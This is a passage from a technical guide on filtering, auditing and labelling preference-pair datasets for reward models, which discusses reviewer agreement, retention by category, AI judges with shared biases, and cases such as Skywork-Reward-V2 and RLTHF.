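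Lin and colleagues put the best share between 50% and 60%, and suggest that a stricter filter leaves only simple preferences. Their check on the labels explains why a mild filter works. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label less than half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time for the fifth with the largest. If GPT-4 is roughly right, the first group has no margin and falls far short of the rule above. But the ranking ignores which answer scored higher, so the filter keeps pairs on which the reward model firmly prefers the rejected answer, and a person should read those first.

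Filtering by reviewer instead of by pair gives similar results. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers ordinary chatbot users who sometimes see two answers and click on one. Some read both, and others click on anything. The platform can't give them test questions, but it can take the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users will pick the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones will pick each about half the time. An algorithm uses these choices to estimate how attentive each user is.

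Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 pairs each, using a reward model for attentive choices and a coin toss for careless ones. They trained a language model with DPO, either on all the labels or on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In a population where a fifth of the users were careless, filtering raised the win rate over the original model from 63% to 67% on one set of instructions and from 67% to 73% on another. In a population with a smoother range of attentiveness, the gains were 6 points and 1 point.

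The best threshold was always intermediate, but it depended on how attentive the users were. Keeping 80% of users was best when most were attentive, and a stricter cut was best when more were careless. The formula correctly predicts the direction of this shift, but not how much to filter. In the smoother population, it predicted that dropping the least attentive fifth would reduce the dataset's worth by about 8%, yet the trained model improved. The pairs came from models of very different quality, so many had an obvious winner, and reversed labels do the most damage on such pairs.

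Filtering also helps only if the filter can identify the bad labels. When both answers came from the same model, careful and careless users made the same pattern of choices, and filtering left the win rate at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, would have raised it to 67%. The simulated gains are probably close to the best case, because real users' carelessness is harder to filter out than random choices.

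Together, the experiments favour a mild filter over none when many labels are bad and there is a way to identify them. They give little support for requiring unanimous agreement as a general rule for training data.

### Diminishing returns

Each further check removes fewer wrong labels and a larger share of right ones. The clearest figures come from a dataset of single answers rather than pairs. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a language model judge, in five passes, whether each of 4.2 million answers did what the user asked. People labelled 450 of the answers, and Glass and Miron counted how many remained if they dropped an answer as soon as one pass gave a different result from the others. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures.

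| Concordant passes required | Answers kept | Agreement with people | Wrong labels removed by this pass | Right labels removed by this pass | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 83.3% | – | – | 200 |
| 2 | 388 | 87.6% | 27 | 35 | 220 |
| 3 | 345 | 89.6% | 12 | 31 | 216 |
| 4 | 318 | 91.5% | 9 | 18 | 219 |
| 5 | 300 | 92.0% | 3 | 15 | 212 |

The second pass provides nearly all of the benefit of filtering. By the fifth pass, the filter discards five correct labels for every incorrect one. The last column applies the formula for pairs to a different kind of label, so only its trend is informative. That trend is flat after the second pass.

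Strict filtering discards a larger share of this sample than of the full dataset, because the researchers deliberately filled a third of the sample with answers on which the passes disagreed. Such answers make up only 4% of the full dataset, so requiring five passes to agree keeps 96% of it. Filtering also improves agreement with people less in the full dataset. When the results are weighted to match it, agreement rises from 95.8% for a single pass to 97.2% for unanimous passes.

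Repeating the passes only removes answers that the model judges inconsistently. As Glass and Miron point out, it doesn't improve any label, so an error that the model makes every time survives. When a different model judged 2,000 answers that all five passes had marked as failing the request, it agreed on only 19.5% of them. In the human-checked sample, people agreed with most of the first model's "fail" labels, so the second model was usually wrong, but five identical verdicts from one model could not have shown which model was right.

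### Which pairs disappear first

A retention rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for removal. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test of AI judges with text, pictures, video and sound. Reviewers wrote a criterion for each comparison, and three of them then chose the better answer by that criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and 15% for conflicting preferences, leaving 3,725. They therefore kept 62%, or about 65% if the 15% refers to what was left after the first step. IF-RewardBench kept a similar share of its pairs, 71.2%, under quite different rules. Removing an item with an invalid criterion loses nothing, because the question is faulty, but removing items with conflicting preferences may discard the most interesting pairs in the set.

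A filter can bias the data even when every label it keeps is correct, as the Moon example shows. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one technical, and 1,000 in which the correct answer is technical and the wrong one plain. Plain wording wins in exactly half, so it doesn't predict the label. Reviewers are right 95% of the time on the first kind, but only 75% of the time on the second, where style conflicts with correctness. If the developer keeps only pairs whose label two reviewers confirm, about 900 of the first kind and 560 of the second remain. The plain answer now wins in 62% of pairs, so wording predicts the label, which the developer had tried to avoid. The filter has also removed many of the pairs that teach a model to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one in a more appealing style.

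Filtering for agreement also reduces the share of labels that reflect minority tastes, even more than majority voting does. If 70% of reviewers prefer a plain explanation, 84% of the remaining labels favour it when two reviewers must agree, and 93% do when three must agree.

A team can detect this by counting the pairs in each category before and after filtering. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that reviewers give the usual verdict 95%, 85%, 70% and 65% of the time in the four categories.

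| Category | Before | Two reviewers agree | Three reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and mathematics | 4,000 (40%) | 3,620 (49%) | 3,430 (56%) |
| Several constraints | 2,000 (20%) | 1,490 (20%) | 1,235 (20%) |
| Style and tone | 3,000 (30%) | 1,740 (24%) | 1,110 (18%) |
| Personal advice | 1,000 (10%) | 545 (7%) | 318 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 7,395 | 6,093 |

Filtering kept 61% of the pairs overall but removed almost two thirds of the style pairs and more than two thirds of the advice pairs. Retention should therefore be counted by type of pair, and the count should also cover length, language and the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. For example, the answers in the *COMPORCA* data that failed the request averaged 216 characters, against 504 for the others, and were about 15 times as common in one group of reading tasks as in the worked-reasoning tasks. Removing them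 changes the mix of tasks and the typical answer length, but only slightly, because they make up so little of the data.

Some teams control the mix of pairs directly. Lin and colleagues kept the ratio of helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs constant at every level of strictness. Nie and colleagues sampled conversations to match either real use or set targets for features such as language, conversation length and difficulty. They also compared emoji, formatting and length between chosen and rejected answers. When filtering depletes a category, it is usually better to send its disputed pairs to another reviewer than to restore the proportions by discarding easy pairs, which is wasteful.

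### A procedure for training sets

1. Remove pairs with faults that don't depend on anyone's preference, such as a missing answer, an instruction nobody can interpret, or a reviewer who failed the attention checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements on grounds like these before looking at consistency.

2. Sort the remaining pairs by how far the verdicts agree, and have an expert settle about 100 factual pairs from each group. If 70 of the 100 labels in a group are right, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%.

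3. Drop a group if its margin is less than half the average. If it is above that, keep the majority label or, for questions of taste, a graded one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds its training labels from several verdicts per pair in this way. Where a label is plainly backwards, reversing it saves the pair, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) does on a large scale with AI judges.

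4. Count the categories and style markers before and after, and get further verdicts where the filter has cut too deeply.

5. Train on the full set, the filtered set and a random sample as large as the filtered one. If the filtered set beats the random sample but not the full set, the filter picks good pairs but removes too many. Repeating one of the runs shows how large a difference chance alone can make.

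Teams that can't afford the training runs can start with how much each pair costs. If pairs are cheap and the questions are matters of taste, labeling more pairs once each is a sensible default. If pairs are expensive or the questions are factual, two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, will do better than requiring unanimity.

### A procedure for test sets

Test sets need stricter filtering because adding pairs doesn't correct for wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge scores 90%, no matter how large the test set is. Two judges that are actually right 90% and 80% of the time score 82% and 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. Test sets are also small enough for a team to pay for three reviewers per pair.

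A team can require reliable labels without dropping every disputed pair, which would leave an easy test on which most judges do well. An expert should settle disputes about facts, and those pairs should stay. When reviewers disagree about taste, the team can add a description of the reader or the style and ask again, dropping the pair only if they still disagree. A test restricted to strong preferences has more dependable labels, but its scores apply only to clear cases.

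The filter should not depend on the judge that the team wants to test, or on a closely related model. If the team removes every pair on which a reward model's preference differs from the label, that reward model will score 100% on the remaining pairs.

A team with few reviewers can also follow Glass and Miron by including more disputed pairs than occur naturally, then weighting the results to match the true proportions. The report should then give both the raw and weighted figures, with separate scores for pairs the reviewers agreed on immediately and pairs an expert had to settle.

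## Extending human checks to large datasets with AI judges

Public datasets now contain tens of millions of training pairs. Having people judge 40 million pairs once would cost $32 million at the 80 cents per judgement that reviewers earned for HREF. People can therefore read only a small part of such a dataset. A team can use that part to estimate the quality of the rest, or to guide an AI judge that checks it.

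### Auditing a sample

In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) built VC-IFDPO, a set of 10,000 preference pairs for instructions about pictures, such as a request to describe only the pedestrians in a street scene. A model wrote the chosen answer from the full instruction. For the rejected answer, the researchers either removed some of the constraints from the instruction or masked the relevant part of the picture. They labeled the pairs on the assumption that this second answer would be worse.

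To test the assumption, two trained reviewers independently judged 200 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as valid only if both reviewers preferred the chosen answer, and 80% of the pairs passed. They give no margin of uncertainty, but anyone can calculate one. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

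where $\hat p$ is the share that passed, $n$ is the number of pairs checked, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 0.80 and 200, this gives (0.8096 ± 0.0563) / 1.0192, or about 74% to 85%. Between 7,400 and 8,500 of the 10,000 pairs would probably pass the same check.

The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size. The same 200 verdicts would give almost the same range for a set of 40 million pairs. With 50 pairs the range would be 67% to 89%, and with 800 it would be 77% to 83%, so halving the width takes about four times as many pairs. Even if all 200 pairs had passed, up to about 2% of the full set could still be bad.

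All of this assumes a random sample, and He, Ju and colleagues don't say how they picked the 200 pairs. If they took the first 200 in a file, those may all come from one source. The interval also applies only to the whole set. VC-IFDPO draws on ten types of visual constraint, such as counting objects or reading text in the picture. If the sample covered them evenly, each type had about 20 pairs, and a pass rate of 16 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

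The 80% figure doesn't show what was wrong with the other pairs. The researchers report an overall agreement score of 0.86 but don't specify the measure. If it is raw agreement on these pairs, the reviewers disagreed on 14% of them and both rejected the label on 6%, which would suggest ambiguous pairs. If it is Cohen's kappa for whether the label was right, they disagreed on only about 4% and both rejected the label on 16%, which would suggest wrong labels. The four counts recommended earlier for agreement reports would show which is the case.

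A valid pair may also have a flawed chosen answer. The chosen answers came from a companion dataset, and in a separate sample of 200 from that dataset, only 84% met at least 83% of their constraints. The VC-IFDPO audit checked which answer in each pair was better, so it couldn't show when both broke a constraint.

The rejected answers may be the weaker part of the design. The trained model scored 64.4% on the researchers' benchmark when they generated these answers with a third of the constraints removed, and 68.8% when they removed all of them. A model often meets a constraint by accident, so removing only a few probably leaves many pairs with no real difference between the two answers. Counting the failed pairs separately for each method would show whether this is the cause.

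The audit implies that about 2,000 of the 9,800 unread pairs would fail, but it doesn't identify them. Repairing the 40 failures in the sample would lower the dataset's failure rate by less than half a percentage point.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 used human verdicts on 40 million pairs

The developer Skywork AI combined human reviewers with AI judges to find bad pairs that nobody had read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes collecting 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contained instructions or answers written by language models. The process had two stages, and people took part only in the first.

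1. **Build a human-checked set.** Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Reviewers corrected the notes and judged the pair. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but not leave the verdict to them.

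2. **Find the reward model's mistakes.** The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair it got wrong, a program retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved fewer where the model was right, for example four if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 60% and one if it gave 90%.

3. **Label the retrieved pairs with AI judges.** For each of these pairs, the program looked up similar human-checked pairs and put up to eight of them, with their labels, into the judges' prompt. Several language models judged the pair several times each, with the answers in random order, and the program combined their verdicts. The newly labelled pairs went into the next round of training. After eight rounds, about a million pairs had gone through this stage.

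4. **Filter the rest automatically.** In the second stage, a pair kept its label if the best reward model so far agreed with it. If that model disagreed, the AI judges decided, again with human-checked examples in their prompt. The researchers also trained a second reward model on nothing but human-checked pairs. In a further filter, a label had to match this model and either the AI judges or the first reward model.

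Fewer than 20 reviewers produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months. That implies roughly 100,000 judgements, or one for every 400 pairs in the collection. Each judgement cost between 10 and 70 cents, so the human work probably cost less than $100,000.

### What the human part contributed

The researchers tested parts of the process separately. They started from a seed model trained only on the initial data and measured each change by a reward model's average score on public benchmarks.

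| Who checked the added pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| AI judges alone | 0.1 |
| People | 2.3 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| People who saw only the conversation and the answers | 0.4 |
| People who also had the AI-written notes and guideline | 1.1 |
| People who also had search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Filtering the pairs with AI judges produced almost no improvement. Including human-checked examples in the judges' prompt added another 0.9 points, still much less than the gain from having people check the pairs. But those people could consult AI models and overrule them, so the comparison is between AI judges alone and people with AI help.

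In the second experiment, the same reviewers worked on three different subsets. Models trained on these subsets before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points, so the step from 0.4 to 1.1 could be mostly chance, but the step from 1.1 to 3.2 is too large for that. Giving reviewers only the two answers apparently wastes much of their time.

Both experiments covered only the first round. Over all eight rounds, the score reached 74.2 points without human guidance and 79.0 with it. The researchers also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added those pairs back, which helps only if most of the rejected labels were wrong. This raised the score by 4.0 points in the guided run but by only 0.3 in the unguided one.

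In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no gain over the seed model. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs did better than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

People then judged random samples of the filter's decisions. They agreed with the filter's label on 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the reversed ones. If those rates held for all 40 million pairs, only about 59% of the original labels would match human judgement. Under the formula from the previous section, such a dataset would be worth about 3% of its size, which would explain why the uncurated pairs helped so little. But this estimate is well below the 70% to 80% of labels that a reward model confirmed in four popular datasets, so the sampled pairs may not represent the whole collection. The researchers don't give the sample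 size. With 50 pairs in each group, the uncertainty ranges would be 74% to 93% for kept pairs and 81% to 97% for reversed ones.

The Skywork researchers evaluated their own pipeline, and some of them also worked as reviewers. Other groups created the benchmarks, so the benchmark scores are more credible than the agreement figures. It would be better evidence if an outside team repeated the human check on a published sample.

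One result that is easy to misread concerns how often each method reproduces the labels in the human-checked set.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The table shows that human examples help AI judges apply a particular team's standards, but not that guided AI judges are more accurate than people. The original reviewers had AI tools when they created the labels, so a method that also uses AI has an advantage over people working without it. The examples in the prompt also came from the same human-checked set, so they reveal its conventions.

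Reviewers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide on. This is sensible for a small team, but it provides the least human guidance on questions of style and taste.

For planning, *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests costs of 50 cents for a human-checked pair, 5 cents for an AI label guided by human examples, and 1 cent for an automatically filtered pair. Its example budget of $50,000 spends half on 50,000 human-checked pairs and half on 500,000 guided labels, which leaves no money for the several million filtered pairs it also includes. The same $50,000 could instead cover 50,000 human-checked pairs, 300,000 guided labels and a million filtered pairs.

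### Sending only doubtful pairs to people

Skywork's reviewers provided examples for the AI judges to follow. Reviewers can instead correct an AI judge's most doubtful labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries.

GPT-4o labelled every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels then scored the same pairs. A program ranked the pairs by how far the chosen answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. Labels at the top of the ranking fit the patterns the reward model had learned, so they are probably right. At the bottom, the rejected answer scored much higher than the chosen one, and the program reversed the label without human review. People labelled the pairs just above those, where the rejected answer scored higher by a smaller margin.

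The researchers trained the next reward model on the pairs near the top and on the human labels, repeating each label several times so that the human labels weren't outnumbered. They repeated the cycle on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label all the data. For comparison, they collected the same number of human labels on random pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the final language model, trained with DPO, beat the model it started from.

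| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People labelled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR. On HH-RLHF, these labels raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Nobody had corrected the held-out pairs, so the reward model must have generalized from the corrections it learned from. Without human labels, the same cycle left accuracy at about 75%.

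The small advantage over all-human labels is less certain because an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided the comparisons. The final reward model matched 91.8% of the HH-RLHF test labels, which would be impossible if a quarter or more of those labels were wrong at random. Earlier estimates suggest an error rate that high, so either the test labels were cleaner than the rest or their errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. In the second case, the model's high accuracy would come partly from reproducing the errors.

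Other evidence supports choosing uncertain pairs for further checks. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) found that a reward model made more ranking errors on pairs it was less certain about, and its method sends those uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge. A team could then have people check the pairs on which the reward model and the judge disagree.

The weakness of this approach is that people rarely see the pairs on which the AI judge is confidently wrong. Xu and colleagues had people check a sample of the confident labels before starting, but the sample contained less than 0.1% of the data, which is fewer than 170 pairs for a set the size of HH-RLHF. Such a sample will show whether the judge has misunderstood the task, but it may well miss a bias that affects one pair in fifty.

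### Filtering with a reward model and no reviewers

Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs without any human checks. They had already found that a reward model often disagreed with the labels in open DPO datasets, and they used its scores to build a new mixture from five of those datasets. They kept a pair if the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one and high enough for its dataset, and a language model rated the instruction as well written and not very easy.

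The first version had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Compared with training on TuluDPO, training on this version gave an average score over 14 benchmarks that was only slightly higher for one of the two models tested, and it gave worse results on following instructions and programming. The filter had removed too many requests for information and too many reasoning tasks.

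The researchers then put back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, as well as 3,000 pairs of the depleted types, for which they accepted instructions of average quality. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

| Model | TuluDPO | First version | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.96 | 54.16 | 56.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.56 | 60.48 | 62.05 |

Restoring those 20,000 pairs contributed more to the result than the original filter did. In further tests, filtering by instruction quality, task or reward alone was not enough. A reward model's score therefore helps find suspicious labels but is a poor way to decide which pairs a dataset needs.

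The improvement on benchmarks is good evidence that the mixture is better for training. It doesn't establish that the labels are right, because no person checked which response in each pair was better. Repeating part of the analysis with another reward model gave similar results, but that supports the labels only if the two models make different mistakes.

### When the judge and the dataset share a bias

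Suppose an AI judge favours technical wording, and a team uses it to label 1,000 pairs of answers about the Moon. The judge is right 95% of the time on the 500 pairs where the correct answer is technical and the wrong one plain, but only 60% of the time on the 500 where the correct answer is plain. Overall, 77.5% of the labels are correct.

The team then asks a second AI judge to check the labels. If this judge also favors technical wording, it makes mostly the same mistakes and might confirm 98% of the labels. A reward model trained on the pairs learns to score technical wording higher, and an AI judge with the same bias gives the result a high score. The automatic checks all agree, even though nearly a quarter of the labels are wrong.

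AI judges are likely to share biases because they have so much in common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data. Its human check of the filter also included older reward models, and shows that a second reward model of the same kind adds little.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
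|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New model trained on AI labels guided by people | 78% | 79% |
| New model trained only on human-checked pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone. The improvement came with the models trained on new human judgements. Differences of a point or two can't be interpreted without the sample sizes, but the gap between 60% and 92% is hard to attribute to chance.

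Human-guided filtering also seems to have reduced the bias towards style. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style, Skywork's earlier model scored 49.3% and a new one of the same size scored 86.5%.

Some studies use AI models both to label the data and to measure success. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the rest. They weighted each new pair by the small model's confidence:

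$$C = 2\left(\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) - 0.5\right)$$

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0, and one with a gap of 2 gets 0.76. The researchers report that a larger model trained this way did better than one trained on human labels, and that even 20% of the labels was enough. But they measured success by how often another reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of its starting version, and they ran each experiment only once. If the labelling model and the scoring model both favoured long answers, the method would succeed on this measure whether or not people liked the results. The weighting would make this worse, because a judge can be most confident where its bias is strongest.

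The size of the bias varies widely. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias on a controlled set of 375 pairs and found values from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction. A team should therefore test the judge it plans to use instead of relying on a published figure.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for making suitable test pairs. One makes an answer vaguer, and another makes it more precise at about the same length. Others add or remove technical terms. People have to read these pairs before anyone uses them, because the prompt for the vague version also includes an instruction to mention more topics, which changes the content.

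### A human-checked set that stays separate

The surest way to expose a shared bias is to compare the judge's labels with people's on pairs that weren't used to build the judge. In the Moon example, reviewers could check 100 pairs in which the correct answer is technical and 100 in which it is plain. If they confirm 95 labels in the first group and 60 in the second, the intervals are 89% to 98% and 50% to 69%. Chance can't reasonably explain a gap this large, so the team knows which kind of pair to fix. A random audit of 200 pairs would have revealed a problem without showing which kind of pair caused it.

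Skywork's human-checked set couldn't serve this purpose because the researchers also used it to choose between versions of the reward model, supply examples for the AI judges and train the second reward model. They kept another human-labelled set for occasional checks. Researchers must keep a separate set out of the judge's prompt and the training data, and must not use it to choose the filter's settings. Its reviewers shouldn't see the AI verdicts.

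*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target because they also contain the labelers' biases. If reviewers share the judge's preference for confident or technical answers, they will confirm its mistakes. The separate set therefore needs the stricter review described earlier for test sets. This review is still needed with good AI judges, since even the best one on IF-RewardBench reproduced the confirmed order less well than new human reviewers did.

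If a team draws a random sample before it filters the data, the same human verdicts can also measure how well the filter works. Suppose people check 400 random pairs and find 320 correct labels. The filter then processes the whole dataset without ever using these verdicts.

| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter | 234 | 26 | 90% |
| Removed by the filter | 86 | 54 | 61% |
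| All | 320 | 80 | 80% |

The 260 pairs that passed the filter are still a random sample of everything it kept, so between about 86% and 93% of the remaining labels are probably correct. The filter also removed 86 correct labels along with 54 wrong ones (second row), a loss that an audit of the finished dataset would miss. If the team changes the filter after seeing these figures, it needs a new sample to test the new version.
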